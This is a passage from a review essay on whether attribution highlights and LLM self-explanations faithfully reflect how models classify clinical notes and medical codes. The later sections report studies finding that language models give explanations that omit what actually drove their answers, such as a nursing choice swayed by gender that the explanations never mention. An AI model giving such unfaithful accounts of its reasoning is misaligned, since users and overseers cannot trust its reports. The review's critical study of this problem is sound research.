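| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 53.4 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.4 | 26.1 | 4.9 | 12.5 |

Attention and the plain gradient did well on diabetes, while integrated gradients, the method with the strongest theoretical backing, did worst. No method did well on anaemia. The figures are uncertain, especially for RoBERTa, where the 95% interval for gradient times input on anaemia runs from about −14 to 32. Madsen and colleagues found no method that was best across their eight datasets, and they conclude that developers have to measure faithfulness for each task and model.

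The anaemia result is hard to interpret because low scores could mean either that the methods rank words badly or that the notes repeat the evidence so often that masking the right words first makes little difference. The notes also average over 2,200 tokens, so each round of masking for the LSTM removes more than 200, far more than any display would highlight.

A more basic problem with retraining is that the test no longer examines the model in use. It shows whether some model of the same design could learn from the highlighted words, but a hospital wants to know whether its own classifier used them. Retraining many times also takes a lot of compute, and Madsen and colleagues consider it infeasible for SHAP.

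The masking can also leak the answer, because researchers usually compute the scores for the correct label. If "insulin" is masked only in the notes of diabetic patients, the retrained model can learn that an unmasked "insulin" means the patient is not diabetic. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more.

### Training the model to accept damaged text

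Another fix is to train the classifier on damaged text from the start. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every input to each training batch, keeping the label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on damaged texts improved by up to 22.9 points.

Deletion scores often got worse after the model was trained on fragments. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of LIME's highlights fell from 52.0 to 36.3 (out of 100). Hase and colleagues take such drops as a sign that the earlier scores were inflated, because it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme with inputs unlike those it was trained on. That is plausible, but the model may also have learned from the fragments to draw on more of the text, in which case deleting a few words would matter less even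 if the earlier scores weren't inflated.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this idea by leaving half of each training batch intact and masking the other half at random rates from 0% to 100%. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on any of 16 datasets, including the diabetes and anaemia notes, though it needed up to about twice as much training. A statistical check on the model's internal values consistently classed masked inputs as familiar only after this training, though passing such a check does not prove that there is no problem.

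This training gives the output on a masked note a clear meaning. The model does best in training if it outputs the probability of the label given the words that remain, and with every word masked that is simply how common the label is. A fall in the output then means, at least approximately, that the missing words were evidence. Methods that work by deletion benefit most. On film-review sentences, leave-one-out scored 171 on the percentage scale above and the length of the gradient scored 40. (Signed scores can exceed 100 because they let the test remove only the words that support the correct label, which can tip the model into the opposite one.)

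This seems the most useful repair so far for a hospital that trains its own classifier, because the hospital can test the same model it uses. It doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained. Madsen and colleagues designed it for models like BERT, which are first trained on masked text, and they leave text-generating models to later work.

### Filling the gaps instead

When retraining is not an option, testers can try to keep the altered text closer to normal by removing less of it. *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes a procedure that removes a limited, randomly chosen part of the input at a time. However, removing less text also makes the effects smaller. In a note that mentions diabetes five times, removing one or two mentions may change nothing.

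*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) has a second language model write fluent replacements for the highlighted words. The resulting texts passed as typical input for the model under test. The ranking of attribution methods changed significantly when the researchers used cruder edits, such as inserting a placeholder or deleting the words, so a published ranking may depend on the type of edit. In medical text, fluent replacements can also introduce new evidence. If the second model changes "denies pain" to "reports pain", the resulting change in output reflects the new evidence rather than the removal of the old.

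### Comparing scores between models

A hospital choosing between two classifiers might prefer the one whose highlights score better on a deletion test. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why that can go wrong even when the highlights are perfect. They take two models that each add up four weighted features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. For these models the correct attribution is known, since it is just the weights. Removing features from the largest down and averaging the fall in output gives

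$$\frac{0.4+0.7+0.9+1.0}{4} = 0.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.7+0.9+1.0+1.0}{4} = 0.90$$

The second model gets the better comprehensiveness score only because it relies on fewer features. In trained models the gap can be much larger. On short business reviews, the best possible score for any ranking of the words averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared these scores across models. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) had also warned against such comparisons.

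Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores possible for each model and text, and report where the actual score falls between them:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Both simple models then get a perfect score of 1. With trained models, normalising often changed which model looked more faithful but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model. Someone who only wants to choose between LIME and SHAP for one classifier can usually skip normalisation.

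Finding the two limits exactly would require trying every order of deletion, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search. The search took about ten minutes on a fast processor for a text of 512 tokens. The number of model runs grows with the square of the length, so a summary of 1,024 tokens would need four times as many. Models trained on news articles needed a search 200 times as wide as the other models did. Normalising also does not solve the problem of off-distribution inputs, because the search for the limits runs the model on masked text too.

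In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a classifier on human-rights judgments with and without an extra penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Classification performance was the same, but the sufficiency of SHAP's highlights got worse in all five training runs. A penalty built from arbitrarily shuffled word pairs had the same effect. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that the explanations became less faithful. But on Edin and colleagues' analysis, sufficiency would also get worse if the penalty had led the model to spread its reliance over more words while SHAP described it as accurately as before. A hospital that retrained its classifier and saw the deletion scores change would face the same ambiguity, even if accuracy had not changed.

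## Evidence spans for medical billing codes

After a patient leaves hospital, a professional coder reads the records and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and statistics. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, note that the coder may have to read thousands of words and choose from more than 140,000 codes. Software can suggest codes, but the coder still has to find the text that supports each one, which a highlight can point out.

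Medical coding is probably the best use for highlights on clinical text, because the coder can check them without knowing how the model works. If the software suggests the code for hypertension and highlights "HTN", the coder reads the sentence around it and decides whether the note documents hypertension. *From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that coding only standardises what doctors have already written down, so the coder doesn't need to make a new diagnosis. A passage that documents hypertension therefore justifies the code even if the model relied on something else.

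Faithfulness still matters when the suggested code is wrong. If a model assigns a diabetes code because the note mentions the patient's diabetic mother, a faithful highlight would mark that mention and help the coder see the mistake. A merely plausible highlight might instead mark a high blood sugar reading elsewhere in the note. Edin and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful highlights could lead coders to accept incorrect codes.

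### CAML and the physician's ratings

An influential early system was CAML, which Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and others published in 2018 and which later featured in the attention debate. CAML learns separate attention weights for every code, so it can highlight different words in the same note for each code it suggests. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, give the calculation for code $l$, which in the notation used earlier is

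$$a_{il} = \frac{e^{u_l \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_l \cdot h_j}}, \qquad p_l = \sigma\Big(z_l \cdot \sum_i a_{il}\, h_i\Big)$$

where $u_l$ and $z_l$ are lists of numbers learned for that code, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The hidden states $h_i$ come from a convolutional network, which combines each word only with its near neighbours. The mixing problem is therefore less severe than in a BiLSTM.

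*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) describes how a physician evaluated CAML's evidence. For each of 100 examples, the physician saw a code and four 14-token snippets, each from a different method, and judged whether each snippet was informative. The physician found CAML's snippets informative 46 times, compared with 41 for a simple linear classifier and 36 for another neural network.

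The fourth method, which scored 48, used no trained coding model. It picked the four consecutive words most similar to the code's official description, plus five words on either side. This snippet would be the same whichever classifier had suggested the code, so it can't be faithful to any of them. The method's score shows that equally convincing evidence can be produced without any information about the model, although a difference of two snippets, judged by one physician, doesn't show that text search is better than CAML.

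### A readable imitation of the coding model

Wood-Doughty and colleagues wanted to explain DR-CAML, a variant of CAML, with a model that people can read. They trained 8,922 linear models, one for each code in MIMIC-III, to reproduce DR-CAML's outputs from the words in a note. The training did not use the correct codes. Each of LIME's linear models covers a single note, while these cover the whole dataset. They also did not require copies of notes with words removed, as LIME does.

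To measure faithfulness, the researchers compared the linear models' outputs with DR-CAML's on new notes. The correlation was 0.79, and the linear models were very good at ranking notes by whether DR-CAML would assign a given code (an average AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). They were much worse at reproducing its decisions, with an F1 of 0.416 over all codes. The cut-off of 0.5 may be part of the reason, since the linear models' outputs are not true probabilities.

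Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the imitation "quite faithful", which seems generous given that F1 score. Matching predictions would also be weak evidence that the two models rely on the same words, since a linear model that relies on "metformin" could reproduce the predictions of a network that relies on "diabetes". The researchers sensibly suggest checking that the models agree on a prediction before using the linear model to explain the network, but this check would not reveal that they rely on different words.

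Their evidence on plausibility is weaker still. They trained a classifier to predict how the original physician would have rated each snippet, instead of asking a physician. The classifier rated 65 of 99 snippets from the linear models as informative, against 48 from DR-CAML. But it was right only 67% of the time, and always answering "not informative" would have been right 58% of the time, since 42% of the original snippets were informative. When they allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges for the two methods overlapped heavily (39 to 59 and 34 to 52).

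They also propose using the linear models instead of DR-CAML where explanations matter more than accuracy. That would remove the question of whether one model faithfully explains another, but F1 measured against the correct codes would fall from 0.536 to 0.326.

### Evidence marked by professional coders

MDACE, a dataset that Cheng and colleagues released in 2023, made it possible to compare highlights with evidence chosen by coders. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) describes how two teams of professional coders reviewed records from 302 MIMIC-III admissions, assigned new codes and marked the supporting text. One team marked enough evidence to justify each code. The other worked on a subset of the documents and marked all the evidence it found. Together they marked 9,499 spans, averaging about two tokens each.

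Even professional coders disagree about which text is evidence for a code. In the 118 documents that both teams reviewed, Beckh and colleagues found 331 codes in common. The evidence one team marked as complete should include what the other team marked as sufficient, but it did for only 55 of the 331. Some spans also make little sense alone, such as "in the distant past" as evidence of former smoking.

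Cheng and colleagues trained a model's attention weights to match the human evidence spans. This makes highlights more plausible, but each new version of the code system needs new annotations. Edin and colleagues tried to reach the same quality without training on spans. They trained five versions of a transformer coding model, each from ten random starting points, and compared their highlights with human spans in 61 discharge summaries.

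One version of the model learned from the human spans, and the rest learned only from the codes. Three of the code-only versions had extra training to discourage reliance on irrelevant words. Edin and colleagues preferred the one that used token masking. This method looks for a mask that hides about 90% of the tokens but barely changes the model's output, then trains the model to give similar outputs with and without the mask.

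They also introduced a highlighting method, AttInGrad, which multiplies a token's attention weight for code $j$ by a gradient score:

$$s_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\big\lVert x_i \odot \nabla_{x_i} f_j(x) \big\rVert_2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the embedding and its gradient component by component, and the bars mean the length of the result. A token scores high only if its attention weight and gradient score are both substantial. The table shows plausibility, measured as agreement with the human spans (F1 out of 100), and how often no token scored high enough to be highlighted.

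| Training | Highlighting method | Agreement with human spans | No highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | Attention | 36.6 | 21.1% |
| Codes and human spans | Attention | 42.2 | 13.5% |
| Codes only | AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.0% |
| Codes only, with token masking | AttInGrad | 41.9 | 2.8% |
| Codes and human spans | AttInGrad | 43.0 | 1.2% |

Edin and colleagues roughly matched the span-trained model, but almost entirely because of AttInGrad. Token masking added only 0.4 points, while scores typically varied by about three points between training runs. As Beckh and colleagues point out, Edin and colleagues' approach also used human span labels, from a separate set of summaries, to choose the score above which a token counts as highlighted.

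An F1 near 42 understates how useful the highlights are, because the annotators often marked only one mention of a repeated diagnosis. If they marked only the first "hypertension", a highlight on the second counts as wrong, although it would be just as useful to a coder.

The faithfulness results were less clear. In deletion tests, AttInGrad did better than attention on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Compared with gradient methods, it had better comprehensiveness but slightly worse sufficiency, even though it matched the human spans far better. The span-trained model with attention had twice the sufficiency score of token masking with AttInGrad, and lower scores are better. But the two models differ, so unless the scores are normalised, the gap may partly reflect how widely each model spreads its reliance across the input.

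Attention also often gave high scores to punctuation and formatting marks. Tokens without letters or digits made up 32.2% of the test summaries but only 5.8% of the human evidence. Edin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information about the surrounding text at these tokens' positions, and that the positions change from one training run to the next. When they set these tokens' scores to zero, attention's agreement with human spans rose from 36.5 to 40.2. As with the underscores in the kidney-stone summaries, this filtering may make the highlights less faithful.

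They suspect that training on human spans similarly corrects the attention weights more than it changes what the model relies on. The span-trained model's highlights were more plausible only with attention-based methods. If the model had learned to use better evidence, the highlights from gradient methods should have become more plausible too.

### The wrong suggestions that nobody tests

Beckh and colleagues looked at these models from the point of view of a hospital that wants to use them. In about 80% of test cases, the span-trained model's highlight included at least one token that the coders had marked. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, judged that about half of the highlights with no marked tokens had the same meaning as the human evidence.

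However, the 586 test cases came from codes that human coders had assigned. The model assigned the code in only 374 of them, so more than a third of the tested highlights were for codes it would not have suggested. The test also left out codes that the model suggested wrongly, because no coder had marked evidence for them. This is a serious gap, since coders review suggestions mainly to reject the wrong ones.

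Some highlights also included drugs, such as "acyclovir" alongside "shingles". Beckh and colleagues doubt that a drug should count as the main evidence, since doctors can prescribe it for other conditions. Yet if the model relied on the drug, the highlight is faithful and gives the coder a reason to check whether the note documents the disease.

### More evidence and better quotations

Li and colleagues criticise MDACE because its coders assigned the codes from scratch. On average, only 37% of a document's codes overlap with those in the original data, from which most coding models learn. Li and colleagues therefore had medical professionals mark evidence for the existing codes in 150 MIMIC-IV summaries. They marked about 36 spans per summary, compared with 14 in MDACE, and included indirect evidence such as medication.

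Li and colleagues tested faithfulness by keeping only the 200 tokens with the most attention, or by deleting them. With only these tokens, which made up 11% to 16% of the text, a transformer called PLM-ICD lost about 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. Deleting them reduced PLM-ICD's performance less than that of an older attention model. Li and colleagues think PLM-ICD is better at finding relevant information in the remaining text. If so, a highlight can contain enough evidence for a code and still leave out much of what the model could use.

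To assess plausibility, they compared attention with passages chosen by Gemini 2 Flash, a large language model. Against the evidence people marked, Gemini had an F1 of 30.1 out of 100 and PLM-ICD's attention had 4.3. The comparison is uneven because the attention highlights always contained 200 tokens, while people marked an average of about 13 per code. Even a 200-token highlight that included every marked token would score only about 12.

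Gemini also had a different task. It received a note and a code and had to find passages that supported the code, so its answers did not reflect how PLM-ICD made its predictions. As with the text search in the CAML evaluation, the most plausible evidence came from a method that could not be faithful to the classifier. Gemini's agreement with the human evidence for hypertension rose from 27.0 to 53.8 when the prompt included a few human-marked examples. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have been about which mentions to mark and how much text to include, rather than about medicine.

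Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to write out its evidence before each code. They first trained it to match 200,000 short spans to codes, after another language model had extracted or written most of the spans. They then trained it on 248 complete documents with marked evidence. On MDACE, it reached an F1 of 57.2 when choosing from about 70,000 codes, compared with 54.8 for PLM-ICD.

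Of the quoted evidence, 98.9% appeared verbatim in the record. The exceptions were mostly small changes, such as "Astha" for "Asthma". The quoted spans overlapped with human evidence by at least one token in 74.5% of cases. In 54.2% of cases, the shared tokens made up more than half of all the tokens in the two spans combined.

These are good results for a coder, who needs quotations that exist and are relevant. One outpatient note describes a woman who sprained her wrist when she hit her arm on a pole while playing tennis. The model coded the sprain, the collision and the sport, and quoted the words supporting each code. The benchmark lists only the sprain and counts the other two codes as errors, but a coder could immediately see that the note supports them.

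The 98.9% shows that the quoted words came from the record, and the 74.5% shows that coders chose some of the same words. Neither figure measures faithfulness. Although the model writes the evidence first, it still has access to the whole record when it produces the code. It could choose the code because of a drug in the medication list and quote "hypertension" because its training examples contained such quotations. The two-part models in ERASER avoid this problem by showing only the evidence to the part that predicts the label. Testing the faithfulness of Zhang and colleagues' model would require changing the quoted passage and checking whether the code also changes.

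### Whether models need the evidence that people cite

Agreement with human evidence would be better evidence of faithfulness if classifiers needed the same words as people. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, provide relevant evidence from cancer pathology reports. Specialists had highlighted passages that identified where a cancer started, on average about 4% of a report. The researchers trained two transformer classifiers, one with an additional attention mechanism for phrases, on different combinations of reports and passages, then measured their accuracy on 22,012 other reports.

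| Training data | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passages only | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Reports with those passages removed | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Full reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Full reports plus 96,679 passages | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Full reports plus 96,679 more reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |

Removing the specialists' evidence from the training reports barely changed accuracy, though it did slightly more harm for rare cancers. The reports may have repeated the same information elsewhere, or the classifiers may have learned from other clues. Either way, a classifier can learn to give the right answer without the passages a specialist would cite. A highlight could therefore match the specialists' evidence perfectly and still misrepresent what the classifier used.

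Adding the passages as extra training examples improved accuracy less than adding the same number of new reports, so Metzner and colleagues recommend labeling more reports if the goal is accuracy. Training on the passages did bring the second classifier's attention closer to the human evidence, but for one of its two attention mechanisms, extra reports worked about as well. The researchers also acknowledge the doubts about whether attention explains a classifier's decisions.

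### Missed codes and predictions without a supporting passage

Highlights help coders check only the codes the software suggests. If the model misses a diagnosis, it highlights no evidence for it, and a coder who reads only the highlighted passages will miss the diagnosis too. In Beckh and colleagues' test, the span-trained model failed to assign the code in 212 of the 586 cases. A coder would still have to read the whole record to find those codes.

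A highlight can also leave out evidence against a code. A note may mention suspected pneumonia on admission and rule it out two days later. The first passage looks like good evidence on its own, and a method with unsigned scores, such as AttInGrad, cannot show that the second counts against the code.

Sometimes the available text contains no evidence for a correct code. Zhang and colleagues had a language model search MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for passages supporting about 1.8 million code assignments, and it found none for 20.6% of them. The search may have missed some evidence, but hospital coders also use the full chart, and the public dataset contains only the discharge summaries. A classifier trained on such data may learn to predict codes from words that are merely associated with them. A faithful highlight would then show text that doesn't justify the code, even when the code is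 correct.

A clinician can check a billing code for hypertension against the passage in the discharge summary that documents the condition. No passage can confirm a prediction that the patient will die within a year or have a long hospital stay. If "pain" is highlighted beside a predicted long stay, the clinician can confirm from the note that the patient had pain, but not that the stay will be long.

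## Large language models that name their own evidence

A hospital can now label its notes without training a classifier, by giving each note to a general-purpose large language model and asking for a label and the findings that justify it. The reply might read "Diabetes: yes. Evidence: HbA1c of 9.1%, metformin." This format can express things that a highlight cannot. For example, a model can write "the patient denies pain", whereas an attribution method has to score "denies" and "pain" separately.

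But the evidence is generated text, as it is when language models quote passages to support billing codes. A language model writes one token at a time, and it computes the probabilities for each token from the note $x$ and whatever it has already written. If it writes the label $y$ first and the evidence $e$ afterwards, the probability of the whole reply is

$$P(y, e \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\; P(e \mid x, y)$$

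The probability of evidence $e$ given note $x$ and label $y$, $P(e \mid x, y)$, is high when such evidence usually accompanies that label in similar notes. A model trained on medical writing will therefore tend to produce what a doctor would have written. The procedure doesn't force that text to match the calculation behind the label, even if the model writes the evidence first.

The evidence a model names could still be faithful. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) that the same weights produce both the label and the explanation. A model could therefore in principle draw on its classification when explaining it, though only experiments can show whether it does.

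### Removing the concepts a model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, a preprint, ran such an experiment on 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. Each question describes a patient and offers five answers. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, three to five key clinical concepts, an answer and a confidence score. For each cited concept, the researchers deleted its explicit mention from the question and asked the model again. They counted the concept as causal if the answer changed:

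$$\text{causal faithfulness} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

The study tested one commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, and five models with public weights, including MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, which are specialised for medicine. The consistency column gives the average share of ten runs on the same question that produced the same answer.

| Model | Correct | Consistency | Cited concepts counted as causal |
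|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 92% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 83% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 92% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 91% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 96% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 73% | 28% |

Overall, 23.3% of cited concepts counted as causal. The rate was 19.2% for symptoms, 21.2% for pathology, 26.1% for diagnostic concepts, 31.1% for treatments and 31.8% for anatomy. Bolla and colleagues advise clinicians to be especially careful with explanations that rely on symptoms.

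The models also rarely cited the same concepts twice. On average, two runs on the same question shared only 3% to 13% of all the concepts they cited. MiniMax and MedGemma gave the same answer to 94% of the questions but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. Some of this difference may be in wording alone, because Bolla and colleagues describe no step for matching synonyms such as "cardiac anomalies" and "heart defect".

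### What an unchanged answer shows

Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" whenever a case contains at least two of four findings: fever, cough, crackles in the lungs and a shadow on the X-ray. If a patient has all four and the model cites them all, removing any one leaves three and the answer stays the same. The model would score zero for causal faithfulness, even though it used every finding it cited. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removing a redundant cue may not change the answer, but they still call such cues "cited-but-unused" and "post-hoc rationalisations", although their test cannot establish either description.

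Redundancy may also explain why symptoms scored lowest, since a patient often has several symptoms that point to the same disease. The category figures are not very reliable, because they cover only 156 symptom concepts and 170 anatomy concepts, out of the several thousand that six models would cite over 150 questions. The researchers also admit that their sorting rules can misclassify concepts, and the rules put "cardiac anomalies" under anatomy.

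In their preprint, Bolla and colleagues claim that models explained their correct answers less faithfully than their wrong ones. When a model was right, 21.2% of its cited concepts counted as causal, compared with 39.8% when it was wrong. The rate was also higher on hard questions than on easy ones. They suspect that models get many questions right through shortcuts and then rationalise. But when an easy case has plenty of clues, losing one should make no difference, so a good doctor would probably show the same pattern.

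Chance changes in the answer distort the score in the opposite direction. If a model gives its most common answer in a share $c$ of runs, two runs on an identical question will differ with a probability of at least $1 - c$. For OpenBioLLM, that is 27%, and 28% of its cited concepts counted as causal, so chance could account for nearly the whole score. For MedGemma, it is only 4%, against a score of 23%. The average over the six models is 12%, about half of the overall figure. (This assumes that the removal tests used the same amount of randomness as the ten repeated runs, which Bolla and colleagues do not specify.)

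Chance may also explain the finding that models with less consistent answers had more causal concepts (a correlation of −0.47). An unstable answer often changes after an edit, whatever the edit removed. Wrong answers are probably less stable than right ones, which would add to the gap between them.

In one of the researchers' own examples, GPT-4o-mini was given the case of a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone. It cited five concepts, three of which counted as causal. Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, were the model's own conclusions. The case as printed names neither, so it is unclear what the researchers could have deleted. The model's answer also changed on one of three paraphrases that were supposed to keep every clinical detail, so the answer may simply have been unstable.

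Asking the unchanged question again and removing concepts that the model did not cite would make the results much easier to interpret. If removing uncited concepts changed 5% of answers, a rate of 23% for cited concepts would mean that the citations are informative about the model, but if both rates were 23%, they would be uninformative. Without these controls, the preprint is good evidence that a cited concept usually doesn't decide the answer by itself, but weak evidence that the models didn't use it.

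### What an explanation leaves out

Testing only the concepts that an explanation cites cannot reveal an influence that it omits. Turpin and colleagues drew attention to such omissions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes one task from that paper, in which a model chose between two people in an ambiguous situation that invited a social stereotype. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence that made one of the two a slightly more plausible choice. Models could then use this evidence to justify a stereotyped choice, and their explanations did not reveal the bias.

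In a similar example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified as a nurse. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age but never gender.

Madsen and colleagues tested whether a model's list of important words was complete. They asked several open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, to list the words without which the answer could not be determined. They then redacted all of those words and asked for the answer again in a new conversation, with "unknown" as an option. An explanation passed only if the model could no longer answer. Because the test removes all the listed words together, a list can pass even if some of its words are redundant, but it fails if the remaining words are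 enough to determine the answer.

Success depended heavily on the model and the task. Mistral did far better than the others on film reviews, while the largest Llama 2 passed consistently only on a test of whether one text follows from another and on simple artificial stories. Asking Llama 2 what a human would conclude, instead of what it would conclude itself, made little difference, which fits the suspicion that these explanations mostly reproduce what people consider important. The tests did not include clinical text, and all the models are now old.

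The method that Matton and colleagues developed covers uncited concepts as well. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes an edited copy for each, with that concept removed or replaced. For medical questions, they used only removals and collected 50 responses to each version. The effect of removing concept $c$ is then

$$\text{effect}(c) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x \setminus c)\,\big\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

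where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of answers $Y$ moved. They compare each concept's effect with the share of explanations that present it as an influence, and the correlation between the two is the faithfulness score. Using many responses per version makes the method less vulnerable to chance than a single changed answer.

On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, where 1 would be perfect. The 90% intervals overlap widely (Claude's runs from 0.01 to 0.59), so the ranking means little. One of the questions describes a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asks how to manage her condition long term. Removing the statement that she was alert and oriented had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all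 mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.07 and 0.10.

Redundancy remains a problem because the edits remove one concept at a time. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. The second language model also makes mistakes. For a man with a heart attack, it listed "reason for the medical visit" and "symptoms" as separate concepts, although both were the same chest pain, sweating and nausea. In another case, it deleted an ultrasound finding of a mass from a question that still asked which cells the mass came from.

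### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different test. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict how the model will answer similar questions. They turned tables of data into short descriptions, including patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or a recurrence of breast cancer. Five other language models then predicted how the tested model would answer a real case that differed in at most two features, first without its explanation and then with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

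$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The explanations of all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The tested models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are much more recent than those in the earlier studies. Mayne and colleagues also found that even a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 78% for one model, Qwen3-32B, because its answers vary from run to run.

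To test whether the benefit comes from self-knowledge, they replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gains fell slightly in all five model families. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Across the families, explanations written without access to the original model's computation gave 88% to 95% of the full benefit. Most of what the explanations convey therefore seems to be what any capable model would cite as relevant to such a case, and a small part seems specific to the model.

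Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors mispredicted the next answer after reading them. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average score may not be enough where safety depends on the worst cases. Their health data are also brief descriptions with a handful of features, whereas a discharge summary can contain hundreds of facts that an explanation could omit.

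### Attribution scores for a large language model

Attribution methods also work on large language models, but they can take a lot of computation. The diabetes summaries in the attention debate averaged 1,858 tokens. Leave-one-out would need one run per token, each on nearly the whole summary, so highlighting a summary of that length would mean processing about 3.5 million tokens. Doubling the length at least quadruples the computation, because it doubles the number of runs and at least doubles the work in each. Scoring whole sentences takes much less computation but is less precise.

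Integrated gradients takes the same number of steps for any length of text, but it requires the model's weights, which vendors of commercial models usually keep private. Asking the model to state its evidence adds perhaps a few dozen tokens to a single run.

Users also have to decide which output to explain. A classifier produces one probability for diabetes, while a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that it gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.30, with the rest spread over other ways to begin the reply. Deleting a formatting instruction lowers these to 0.30 and 0.15. If the score is the fall in the probability of "yes", the instruction looks like strong evidence of diabetes, though "yes" is still twice as likely as "no". Comparing the two answers avoids this:

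$$s_i = \log\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x)}{P(\text{no} \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x \setminus i)}{P(\text{no} \mid x \setminus i)}$$

This score is zero for the formatting instruction. Tan and colleagues' study of benchmark errors, described earlier, used a contrast of this kind.

Deletion tests are harder to design when the model writes out its reasoning before the label. If the software keeps the reasoning fixed while it deletes words from the note, the label may depend almost entirely on the last sentence of the reasoning, and every word in the note will seem unimportant. If the model writes new reasoning after each deletion, the results vary randomly, so the software has to repeat every run. The cheerleading question contains nine concepts and therefore has ten versions. At 50 responses per version, this one short case requires 500 responses.

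The output to explain is clearer when the text already exists. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, look for unsupported statements in patient summaries by running a language model on each summary twice, with and without the hospital record. The basic quantity for token $t$ is

$$\log P(t \mid \text{record}, \text{earlier text}) - \log P(t \mid \text{earlier text})$$

A value near zero means that the record made the token no more likely. Xiao and colleagues combined this value with hundreds of other internal signals and trained a classifier on spans that medical experts had marked as unsupported. On 100 summaries written by doctors, the classifier's average precision with one medical model was about 0.55, compared with 0.13 for the best of eight adapted alternatives. The method needs only two runs for a summary of any length. It can warn a reader that the record may not support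 "metoprolol", but it doesn't identify the evidence behind a diagnosis.

There is still little direct evidence on how faithful attribution scores are for models of this size. The planted-name test described earlier used the much smaller GPT-2, Tan and colleagues had no known answer to check their scores against, and neither study used clinical text.

Some researchers use simpler tools to train or check self-reports. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to name the word that an attribution method ranks as most influential. As the paper acknowledges, nobody knows the truly faithful explanation, so the model may also learn the attribution method's mistakes. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares explanations with evidence from transparent linear classifiers. The comparison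 can show whether an explanation cites words that predict the label in the data, but not whether the language model relied on them.

### GPT-4o against SHAP and integrated gradients

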